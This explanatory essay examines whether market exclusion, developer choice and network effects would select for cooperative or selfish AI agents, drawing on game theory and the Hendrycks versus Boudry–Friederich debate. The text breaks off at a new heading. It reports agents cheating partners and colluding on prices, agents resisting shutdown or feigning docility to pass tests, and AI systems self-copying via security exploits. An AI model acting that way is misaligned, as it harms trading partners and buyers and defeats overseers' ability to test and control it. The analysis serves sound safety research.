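# Selection pressures that could favour cooperative behaviour among AI agents: market exclusion, developer choice and network effects

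## The claim, and what selection among AI agents means

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal over many steps on behalf of a person or firm, its user. Most agents today combine a large language model, which produces text and commands, with software that lets it search, send messages and make payments. As users hand over more of their buying, selling and scheduling, their agents deal with one another, often on behalf of users whose interests conflict. An agent can gain by cheating, for instance by sending worthless goods after the other side has paid, or by taking more than its share of a shared resource.

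Some argue that cooperative AI agents would spread without anyone having to make them ethical first. Agents that cheat would lose business, or their developers would replace them, and most of the remaining agents would keep their bargains. Market exclusion, developer choice and network effects could produce this outcome.

Market exclusion happens when an agent loses trade because partners, platforms or payment systems refuse to deal with it. Human sellers face this in online marketplaces, where a seller who ships broken goods gets bad ratings, and later buyers choose other sellers.

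Developer choice is selection by the firm or person that builds an AI agent or its underlying model. A developer can retrain a model that cheats, or withdraw it, just as a carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes can recall the cars and fit a different part to every later one, whether or not any driver has complained.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more others use it. A shop follows a card company's rules on refunds because so many of its customers carry the card. AI agents could face similar pressure from a protocol, a shared set of technical rules that lets agents from different makers exchange messages, goods or payments. If most trading partners used a protocol that admitted only rule-following agents, an agent outside it would lose trade.

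*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) contains a cautious version of the argument, in which market forces could steer agents towards socially beneficial behaviour, "presuming that the appropriate institutional underpinnings are in place". That is a large condition, since people had to build institutions such as ratings, recalls and card rules, and have to keep paying for them.

### Cooperation and keeping the rules

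From here on, cooperation means an action that leaves the parties better off as a group but requires the agent to take a loss or forgo a gain. Defection means taking a private gain at the other party's expense. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from driving. A driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind him. He would gladly let them pass if he could be sure that none of them would take the space. A driver who passes him and takes it defects. Defection can also be simple overuse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down.

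Norm-following, by contrast, means acting within the rules that a market, platform or group expects its members to keep, whatever the motive. Cooperative acts usually follow these rules too, with price-fixing the standard exception. Suppose every seller in a market uses a pricing agent, and each agent keeps its price high because a cut would lead all the others to cut theirs. Each agent forgoes the extra sales that undercutting would bring, and the sellers together earn more, so they are cooperating with one another. But buyers pay higher prices, and under the market's rules sellers are supposed to compete.

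*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) analyses such a market mathematically. Agents that optimise their long-run profit can sustain high prices in equilibrium, but a single seller can disrupt this by switching to a "no-regret" strategy, a pricing rule that over time does about as well as the best fixed price would have done. The switch caps the average market price, so in this model a seller who defects from collusion benefits buyers.

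A pressure that rewards agents for working well together can also reward them for colluding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, counts collusion as a distinct failure, alongside conflict and miscoordination. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that agents collaborate better with others of their own type, much as networked goods do, and that a supplier could then sell agents on their ability to keep prices high.

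### Why defection wins a single encounter

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the temptation to cheat. In Google DeepMind's (2017) version, each of two suspects does better by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, but if both testify, they serve longer sentences than if both had kept silent.

In one possible version with AI agents, two agents agree to swap data files. They do not know each other's identity and will never meet again. Each agent starts with 1 unit, loses 2 by preparing a proper file, and gains 4 by receiving one. An agent cooperates by sending a proper file and defects by sending junk. The table shows the row agent's payoffs, labelled with the letters game theorists use.

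| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = −1 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Agent defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the other agent sends a proper file, sending junk earns 5 and sending a proper file earns 3. If the other agent sends junk, sending junk earns 1 and sending a proper file loses 1. Defecting, or sending junk, is better by 2 in both cases, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff will defect whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by sending proper files. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't help, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

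Current language models play the game this way. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four such dilemmas, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. It reports that the modern models always defected when they played once and without any supporting institution, regardless of their size or ability to reason at length before answering. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that models have probably met these famous games in their training data, that small changes of framing can shift their behaviour, and that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can solve a textbook problem, but weaker evidence of what a purchasing agent does when it has the chance to cheat a supplier.

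Because the gap is 2, cooperation is the better choice only if something outside the payoff table takes more than 2 from the defector or gives more than 2 to the cooperator. The defector could lose that much through lost future trade or loss of access to a protocol.

### What selection requires

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants last longer and leave more copies than others. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) restates the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: traits vary, offspring inherit them, and survival and reproduction depend on them.

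AI agents vary in their weights, the numbers set during training that determine a model's responses. They also vary in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or user writes for the model, and in the surrounding software, such as memory, tools and spending limits. Weights may not vary much. Hammond and colleagues think many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models, because few firms can afford to train one. Prompts and software are easy to change, so two purchasing agents in the same market may well differ mostly in those.

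Inheritance is close to perfect when people copy a model's weights, which can be duplicated exactly, or a prompt, which passes from one firm to another as plain text. Successive generations of a model resemble each other less closely because each has new weights, although the developer reuses much of the old data and method.

Some AI agents are copied more than others because of choices people make. Hammond and colleagues note that developers, consumers and regulators decide which models are used, banned or copied. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a page of teaching material, suggests that most people and companies would, given the choice, prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. If so, a cooperative agent spreads among users only where its cooperation benefits them.

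Losing trade also does not by itself remove an agent. If ten shops turn a purchasing agent away, its payoff falls, but the population of agents stays the same until the user or the developer acts. The user might notice and change that one agent by rewriting its prompt or switching to another model, or the developer might retrain the model, which can change thousands of agents at once.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a population to meet Lewontin's conditions. Its twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, they answered an arithmetic question for pay. An agent whose balance fell below zero dropped out, and a new agent took its place with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The researchers did not tell the agents the payment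 rule or give them feedback or memory, so no agent could adapt strategically. Rewording alone might still have pushed the prompts in some direction, so the researchers also ran a control in which they removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents to copy at random.

### Replicator dynamics and the intensity of selection

The usual mathematical model of selection is replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. Write x for the share of cooperators, f for a cooperator's average payoff and f̄ for the average payoff of the whole population. Then

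dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

where dx/dt is the rate at which the share changes.

In a population split evenly between cooperators and defectors, agents meet at random to play the game in the table. A cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1 on average. A defector earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. The population average is 2, so the share of cooperators changes at the rate 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5. After 0.1 units of time, it has fallen from 50% to about 45%. Defectors now meet fewer cooperators and earn only 2.8, but that is still 2 more than cooperators earn, so the share of defectors keeps rising until no cooperators remain.

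If every defector now loses 3 units per encounter, for example because partners shun it afterwards, defectors earn 0 when half the population cooperates. Cooperators still earn 1, so the average is 0.5. The rate becomes +0.25, which means the cooperators' share now grows under the same equation.

Tewolde and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on their six models. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* summarises the results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation). Without any institution, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, lost its share of the population. The average rose from 0.587 to 0.992 when the same partners met repeatedly, and from 0.801 to 0.999 when agents could sign contracts that attached payments to actions. The populations were simulated and the games stylised, but the results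 show that selection can favour cooperation or work against it, depending on the rules of the game.

How fast the shares move is a separate matter. Hammond and colleagues use the term "intensity of selection" for how quickly agents take up the successful behaviour of their peers, or how quickly users adopt and discard agents and developers produce and replace them. Willis and colleagues make this a number. In their simulation each user compares notes with a randomly chosen peer and copies the peer's model and general instructions with probability

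1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the intensity. At β = 1, the value they chose, a peer who did better by 0.1 gets copied with probability 0.52, barely more than a coin toss. At β = 10 the same gap gives 0.73. The model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and both would slow real users down. A penalty for defection may thus point the right way and still do little for years, if users seldom change agents.

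Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents, because competition can favour deceptive or vengeful dispositions as readily as helpful ones. Selection pressures are features of the environment that make one kind of agent more likely to survive and multiply. They also list network effects, but use the term more broadly than economists do, to cover any consequence of how agents connect to one another. Examples include errors that spread from agent to agent and failures that affect many agents at once because they share a model.

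### Three questions to keep apart

An argument about selection can go wrong by treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. The easiest claim to accept is that selection acts on AI agents at all, though its strength outside the laboratory is uncertain. Hammond and colleagues regard training as the most salient selection pressure on today's leading models, and say only that replacement after deployment could matter more in future.

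In an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the direction of selection depended on what the market charged agents for. They ran their population in two markets. The first fined agents for wrong answers, and the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 94%. The second ignored errors and charged for each token, the unit of text in which a model writes, and the share fell from 37% to 10%. In the random control it rose to 67%, a change the researchers could not distinguish statistically from chance. The second market unintentionally rewarded wrong answers, because short answers cost less and the model does long multiplication badly without written working. The agents never traded with one another, so the experiment does not test cooperation, but it gives a reason to expect that a market which selects for cheap or fast agents could also unintentionally change how cooperative they are. The researcher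 Dan Hendrycks, who also holds that selection will act on AI, expects it to favour selfish agents, while Boudry and Friederich doubt this as long as people control the selection, as breeders do.

A population of cooperators is secure only if a rare defector does worse than they do. In the bare prisoner's dilemma, a defector does better, earning 4.96 per encounter where 99% cooperate, while a cooperator earns 2.96. An institution that makes defectors earn less than cooperators may also reduce demand for itself. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a human population that includes conditional cooperators, people who cooperate when they can expect cooperation in return. An AI system that makes cooperation credible leads them to cooperate where they would otherwise have defected. In the model, this lowers their material payoff relative to others, so their share of the population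 shrinks, and demand for the system shrinks with it. The result is a theorem about people and is not based on data. Something similar could happen among AI agents if merchants stopped paying for checks once cheating had become rare.

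## Whether selection favours selfish or docile agents

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks set out the best-known case for expecting AI to be selfish. He argued that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition will make selection among them strong. He concluded that the most influential AI systems will probably end up selfish, because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that selection acts on AI but reject his conclusion, because many dog breeders have used selection to make dogs gentle.

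Hendrycks uses "selfish" as biologists do. An agent is selfish if its behaviour helps it to persist and multiply at the expense of others, whatever its intentions, if it has any. A cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks expects many different AI agents, because a bank, an army and a family will each adapt a general model to its own needs. Developers carry over whatever worked in the last version, and rivals imitate the versions that sell best. Generations can also be very short, and if AI systems come to alter and copy themselves, millions could pass in a human lifetime.

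In Hendrycks's next premise, people still choose the agents, but competition between firms and between armies leaves them less and less free to choose on anything except performance. A firm that lets an agent place orders without a manager's approval works faster than one that waits for the manager. After the agent has gone months without a mistake, the manager's check looks like a waste of time, and firms that insist on it lose ground to those that don't. Hendrycks sees the same pattern in the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Neural networks perform better, but even their makers do not fully understand them.

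The agents that perform best may not be the ones people want. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the same options, plus the option of breaking the law when that is profitable and nobody is looking. Over many deals it should earn more, and other companies will copy it. This advantage depends on cheating going unnoticed or costing less than it earns. If trading partners spot the cheat and refuse to deal with it again, the law-abiding agent can come out ahead. An agent that is awkward to switch off also has an advantage, because it stays in use longer than one that is easy to replace.

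Cooperation evolves in nature in several ways, and Hendrycks asks whether any of them would protect people. One is direct reciprocity, as when vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, which may later return the favour. This works only while each side has something to offer, and an AI system far more capable than people might have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ravens. Indirect reciprocity, in which those who help others earn a good reputation and are helped in turn, has the same limit, because a good reputation among people is worth only as much as people can give.

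Kin selection favours helping relatives, who probably carry the same genes. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, a gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Between a person and an AI system, r is roughly zero, so no realistic benefit is large enough. Between two copies of the same model it is close to 1, and kin selection would lead them to favour each other.

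Group selection works when groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. Once people add nothing to a group's success, groups made up only of AI systems would outcompete groups that include people. Hendrycks also considers the hope that very intelligent agents would reason their way to morality. This would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the agents act on them.

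These doubts all concern cooperation between AI systems and people. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity could well emerge among AI systems themselves. Two purchasing agents that trade every week, for example, each have something the other can use. His argument therefore allows for agents keeping their bargains with one another. Part of the danger he describes is that they would cooperate with each other and leave people out, much as pricing agents do when they collude against buyers.

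### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes what he means by natural selection partway through his argument. Lewontin's conditions cover both a breeder choosing which puppies to keep and wolves competing for food, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which no one chooses. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between deliberate and blind selection because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory but think the distinction is decisive for predicting which traits will spread.

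To place AI between these cases, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which each evolving population is a point. Each dimension measures one way in which a population can resemble the textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether a small change in design makes only a small change in success. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, since they multiply without varying.

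AI development differs greatly from textbook natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from rivals, so lineages mix, and they often replace a whole design where evolution would proceed by small changes. They also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this human direction, especially the choice of what survives, the most important difference.

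Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are at best partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates, while AI systems are completely domesticated. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild. Dogs became gentler because breeders killed those that attacked people or kept them from mating. On this view, developers who withdraw a deceitful model put the same pressure on AI.

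Domestication does not guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich stress. Some breeders selected dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Which traits spread depends on what the breeder wants, so the analogy with domestication offers only limited reassurance about trade between agents. The owner of a guard dog wants it to be gentle with the family and fierce with strangers. Similarly, a user who looks only at the price an agent pays may favour one that is docile but uncooperative, obeying its user and cheating everyone else.

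Competition between companies could also lead to agents that no single company wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond to this concern with the history of aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators set standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But the people at risk on a flight are mostly the airline's customers, whereas when a purchasing agent cheats a supplier, the supplier bears the loss and the user who chose the agent gains. Consumer choice alone would therefore favour agents that cheat.

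Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, since it can fail in many more ways and engineers cannot fully explain how a neural network reaches its answers. But they point out that breeders worked for most of history without knowing what a gene was, and that this did not make their selection blind. Even careful breeders sometimes got traits that nobody chose, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous.

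A clever agent might also work out what people select for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would already have to be selfish to deceive people for the sake of its own survival, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They set aside the possibility that selfishness comes from something other than selection, such as a flaw in training, because that isn't Darwinian.

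They do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that reproduce without human choice. AI systems would go "feral" if they began to copy themselves unsupervised, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied. Selection could then favour systems that resist being switched off.

### The exchange of 2026

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that evolvable AI may emerge soon. They define it as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control.

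In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry treats this as much the same distinction as his own between domesticated and feral, and describes one of their ecosystem examples, Tierra. Tierra is a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no person choosing among them. Parasites appear, followed by parasites on the parasites. Because a parasite gains at its host's expense, Tierra is evidence that something like defection can evolve when nobody controls reproduction. However, this evidence comes only from a sealed simulation, and the programs in it are far simpler than AI agents.

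Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem side. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive and has a language model rewrite it. Scores on coding tests largely determine which agents produce further versions. Boudry answers that people wrote the tests, so people still decide which agents reproduce.

They also doubt that domestication will last. Breeders select cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait makes them harder to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, and more intelligent systems may well be harder to control. Boudry points to chess computers, which have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program acts only on a chessboard, and *The Selfish Machine* itself notes that it has no conception of what it is or how it affects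 the world. An agent that can spend money and write software has many more ways to escape control.

Another objection is that anyone can download, alter and share models with open weights. No company controls which versions multiply, and hobbyists, criminals and ordinary firms all choose for their own reasons. Boudry replies that medieval farmers bred crops in the same decentralised way, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on one selfish type. But users who send agents to buy and sell may have very similar aims, because almost all of them want a better price, and thousands of separate choices could then favour the same kind of agent.

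Boudry and Friederich think sharing ideas between developers weakens natural selection because it mixes lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* instead compares such sharing to how bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria, without needing the right mutation themselves. A prompt that makes an agent cheat without getting caught could spread between unrelated agents in the same way.

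When people try to wipe out an evolving population and fail, as can happen with antibiotics, the individuals best at evading the attempt survive and multiply. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that feral AI would be hard to eradicate for this reason, but he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. The same selection applies in markets where people still choose the agents. If platforms expel only the cheats they catch, the remaining cheats will be those best at hiding.

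Boudry also made his case in the journal, in a letter called *Domesticated, Not Feral*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) quote him as calling their view of how close the danger is "overstated". They answer that regulators should not wait for certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They also argue that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so tests may miss a rare failure. For instance, an agent that cheats in one deal out of 100,000 has about a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 test deals without cheating.

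Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security weaknesses to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments suggest that AI systems can carry out one step towards going feral, but not that the copies could survive, vary and multiply for generations outside a laboratory.

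Selfishness may not be the right thing to worry about. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, whom Pilgrim and colleagues list among those who warn of uncontrolled AI evolution, published a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* titled *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Much of this dispute is empirical. Boudry would count deception as genuinely Darwinian if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations and passed the trait on. Researchers could measure how often successive versions of widely used agents deceive their trading partners, and compare this with how quickly users adopt each version. If the more deceptive versions kept gaining users, that would support Hendrycks's prediction, even with people in charge of every copy. If developers kept retraining such agents and the rate of deception fell, domestication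 would be working. Boudry believes it is, and cites the claim that newer models score better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

Testing the claim that intelligence erodes control would require a different comparison. Researchers could give models of increasing ability the same tools and instruction to stop, and record how often each complies. If compliance stayed high as ability rose, Boudry's point about chess computers would also apply to agents.

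The evidence for feral AI would have to be about copying. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful, but say that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model, not only whether the model is capable, biased or deceptive. An obvious measure would be the share of running copies that no person decided to make. The threshold matters because Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one co-author's institute. Such control would be hard to reconcile with models that anyone can download.

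### Selection without strategy

Pilgrim and colleagues offer experimental evidence on the narrower question of how a market rule affects agents that do not know it exists. Their agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer to a problem with five-digit numbers. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, each token of output cost 1, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The agents began at about 310 tokens per answer and 37% accuracy. At that rate, a typical initial agent in either market would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

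The researchers ran both markets and the random control ten times each. The table shows averages over the ten runs.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders (of 20) with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors fined** | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| **Tokens charged** | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| **Random removal** | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

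Selection was harshest where tokens cost money. About two agents went bankrupt in each round there, compared with fewer than one where errors cost money, and in eight of the ten runs every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

Part of the rise to 94% may have come from the rewording. Accuracy also rose in the control, which suggests that the model rewriting the prompts tended to make the agents' answers longer and more accurate. If this drift was real, selection may account for only the last 27 points. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence for selection because it went against the drift. The researchers could not attribute the longer answers in the first market to selection because the difference from the control was too small.

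Accuracy fell in the token market because the agents wrote out less of their working. Across all 1,751 agents, an agent's average token count and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong in the control, so selection had not created it. Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for characteristics that change together under selection because they share a mechanism.

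The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, makes clear why selection on one trait moves the other. If every copy exactly resembles its original, then over one generation the average of any trait z changes by

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is the number of copies an agent has in the next generation, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies and negative when they leave fewer.

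Suppose half the agents write long answers and are right 60% of the time, and the other half write short answers and are right 10% of the time. Average accuracy is 35%. Tokens cost money and payment does not depend on accuracy, so each long-answer agent leaves 0.5 copies on average and each short-answer agent leaves 1.5. The covariance between copies and accuracy is −0.125 and the mean number of copies, w̄, is 1, so average accuracy falls by 12.5 points, to 22.5%.

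This process does not require agents to want money or to plan. Neither the agents in the experiment nor the model that reworded their prompts knew the payment rule. Prompts with lines such as "Silence is mandatory" lasted because agents with those prompts wrote less. Viewed alone, the last round could give the impression that the agents had learned to take the money and skip the work. Pilgrim and colleagues note the resemblance to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing an interest of its own. By the same reasoning, a market that penalised cheating could fill with honest agents even if none of them valued honesty.

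In the terms of the 2026 exchange, this was a breeder scenario. The researchers set the rules and controlled every copy, yet in the token market they still got nearly useless agents. This doesn't contradict Boudry and Friederich, who deny only that domesticated AI will tend towards selfishness and dominance. But breeders also need to know which other traits come with the one they are selecting for. Pilgrim and colleagues mention two examples from training: models that learned to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated ways, and models trained to win people's approval became more flattering and less accurate. For agents that trade, researchers would need to find out whether low cost, speed or hard bargaining comes with a tendency to cheat.

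The experiment doesn't show how common such links are. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and chose arithmetic because they already knew accuracy would depend on written working. Their token market also paid for every answer, right or wrong. A customer who checked the answers would soon stop paying, though real customers sometimes buy work they can't or don't check. The agents also never dealt with one another, so none could cheat a partner or keep a bargain.

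## When refusing to deal with defectors makes cooperation pay

The agents in that market could go bankrupt, but other agents could not refuse to deal with them. Agents that trade with one another can also refuse to deal with defectors. Refusal can reverse the defector's advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, but only if there are enough cooperators and they recognise enough of the defectors they meet.

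### The exclusion condition

Let x be the share of cooperators in the population and q the chance that a cooperator spots a defector and refuses to deal with it. Both sides get 0 from a refused deal, so in the file-swapping game an agent gets its starting unit only if the swap goes ahead. Agents meet at random, defectors accept everyone, and an agent whose deal falls through finds no other partner in that round.

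A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns R. It meets a defector with probability 1 − x, and if it fails to spot the defector, it earns S. A defector earns T from each cooperator that fails to spot it and P from each fellow defector. Cooperators therefore gain on defectors when

xR + (1 − x)(1 − q)S > x(1 − q)T + (1 − x)P

With R = 3, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 1, this simplifies to

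x > (2 − q) / 4q

If cooperators spot 90% of defectors, they need to make up about 31% of the population. If they spot only half, they need to make up 75%. If they spot 40% or fewer, no share is large enough, because a lone defector among cooperators then goes undetected at least 60% of the time and earns at least 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is what the cooperators earn from one another.

Cooperators can also refuse honest partners by mistake. If they refuse 20% of their deals with one another, the first term of the inequality shrinks to 0.8xR, and the share they need at q = 0.9 rises from about 31% to about 37%. The table also includes other values of q and a version in which an agent keeps its starting unit when a deal falls through. The payoffs are invented, so the figures only illustrate how the condition works.

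| Chance of spotting a defector (q) | Share of cooperators needed | If cooperators wrongly refuse 20% of deals with one another | If agents keep 1 unit when a deal falls through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | 25% | 29% | any |
| **0.9** | 31% | 37% | 11% |
| **0.7** | 46% | 59% | 43% |
| **0.5** | 75% | no share is enough | no share is enough |
| **0.4** | no share is enough | no share is enough | no share is enough |

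Wrongful refusals do the most damage where detection is already poor. At q = 0.5 they rule out cooperation, while at q = 0.9 they raise the share of cooperators needed by only 6 percentage points. A stricter check that raised q from 0.7 to 0.9 would lower the share needed as long as cooperators wrongly refused fewer than about 40% of their deals with one another. But each of those refusals would lose the pair a trade worth 6.

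The last column shows how much depends on what an agent has without trading. If it keeps its unit, a cooperator that refuses a defector gets 1, the same as two defectors get from each other, so refusing no longer leaves it worse off than they are. But a refused defector also loses less, and spotting half the defectors is no longer enough at any share. How high q can go in practice depends on how well markets identify agents and record what they do.

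### Why rare cooperators cannot start the process

Suppose cooperators spot 90% of defectors and make up half of the population. They earn 1.45 per encounter on average and defectors earn 0.75, so under replicator dynamics cooperators spread until they take over. If they start at 10% of the population, they earn 0.21 and defectors earn 0.95, so cooperators die out. Nine in ten of a cooperator's encounters are then with defectors, and it earns nothing from those it refuses. Defectors lose little from being refused, since they can still trade with each other.

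Exclusion can therefore protect cooperation that is already common, but it can't start cooperation when agents are matched at random. With the same payoffs and q = 0.9, a handful of cooperators in a large population of defectors would do better than the defectors if the cooperators met each other in more than about 35% of their encounters. A few firms whose agents bought mainly from one another could reach that share.

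Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove a related result for agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent cooperates with some probability and raises or lowers it according to the rewards that follow. Under a rule called "out-for-tat", two agents stay together only if both have just cooperated, and otherwise the learning agent draws a new partner at random. If it plays two rounds before each update, cooperation grows when

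b × variance > 2c

where b is what a partner's cooperation is worth, c is the gain from defecting in a single round, and the variance measures how much agents differ in their probability of cooperating.

If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero. A new partner is then as good as the old one, so agents gain nothing by behaving well to keep a partner. The variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half of the agents always cooperate and the other half never do. In the file-swapping game b is 4 and c is 2, so meeting the condition would require a variance above 1, which is impossible. Playing more rounds per update relaxes the condition, because an agent has longer to benefit from a good partner. Even where the condition holds, the average dynamics stop short of full cooperation. Russell and colleagues prove that the population ends in pure defection if agents change partners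 after every round regardless of what happened.

Agents may also meet the same few partners because of how a network connects them. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 learning agents that could play only their neighbours in a network. In one type of random network, more than 80% of encounters ended in mutual defection in all but one case where the average distance between two agents was below 2.5 steps. In another type, with distances above 3 steps, mutual defection never rose above 60%. An online market where any agent can deal with any other has the shortest distances possible, so it gives rare cooperators little protection from defectors.

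### What a defector has to lose

Refusal deters an agent only if the trade it loses is worth having. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm that cares only about money will supply the quality it promised if no court will enforce the promise. They assumed very favourable conditions. Customers know which firm they are buying from and share what they know at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. A firm caught cheating can't re-enter the industry under a new name.

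Even then, firms cheat if they charge the perfectly competitive price. At that price, an honest firm only covers its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. For honesty to pay, the price must include a premium, and the future premiums a firm would lose by cheating must be worth more than the one-time gain.

Suppose a seller spends 10 on a proper service or 6 on a poor one that looks the same beforehand. If the price is 10 + m, an honest seller earns m in every period. A cheat earns m + 4 once and then nothing. Honesty pays if the future premiums are worth more than 4 today, which means

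m / r > 4, or m > 4r

where r is the interest rate over the time between purchases. At 5%, a premium of 0.20 is enough. If buyers come back so rarely that r is 50%, the premium has to be 2.

In this example, a cheating firm sells no more than an honest one. Klein and Leffler let the cheating firm increase its output, and find that at an interest rate of 5%, a high enough price will still keep firms honest, provided that cheating does not raise a firm's output by more than 20 times its honest level. A manufacturer could hardly expand that much before its customers learned from each other that it was cheating, but a selling agent that can run in thousands of copies might be able to.

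Competition on price also weakens exclusion. To earn more than a lone defector, cooperators need R to exceed (1 − q)T. If price-cutting lowers R from 3 to 1.5 and T from 5 to 3.5, they have to spot more than 57% of defectors instead of more than 40%. Purchasing agents that always pick the cheapest seller could therefore erode the premium that gives sellers a reason to be honest.

The premium also attracts new firms, which would normally drive it down. Klein and Leffler argue that firms can compete instead by investing in things worthless outside the business, such as brand-name advertising. A firm that cheats loses that investment, so customers have reason to trust a firm that has made one. They trace the basic idea to Adam Smith, who noted that goldsmiths earned more than other craftsmen of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

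### Punishment by strangers

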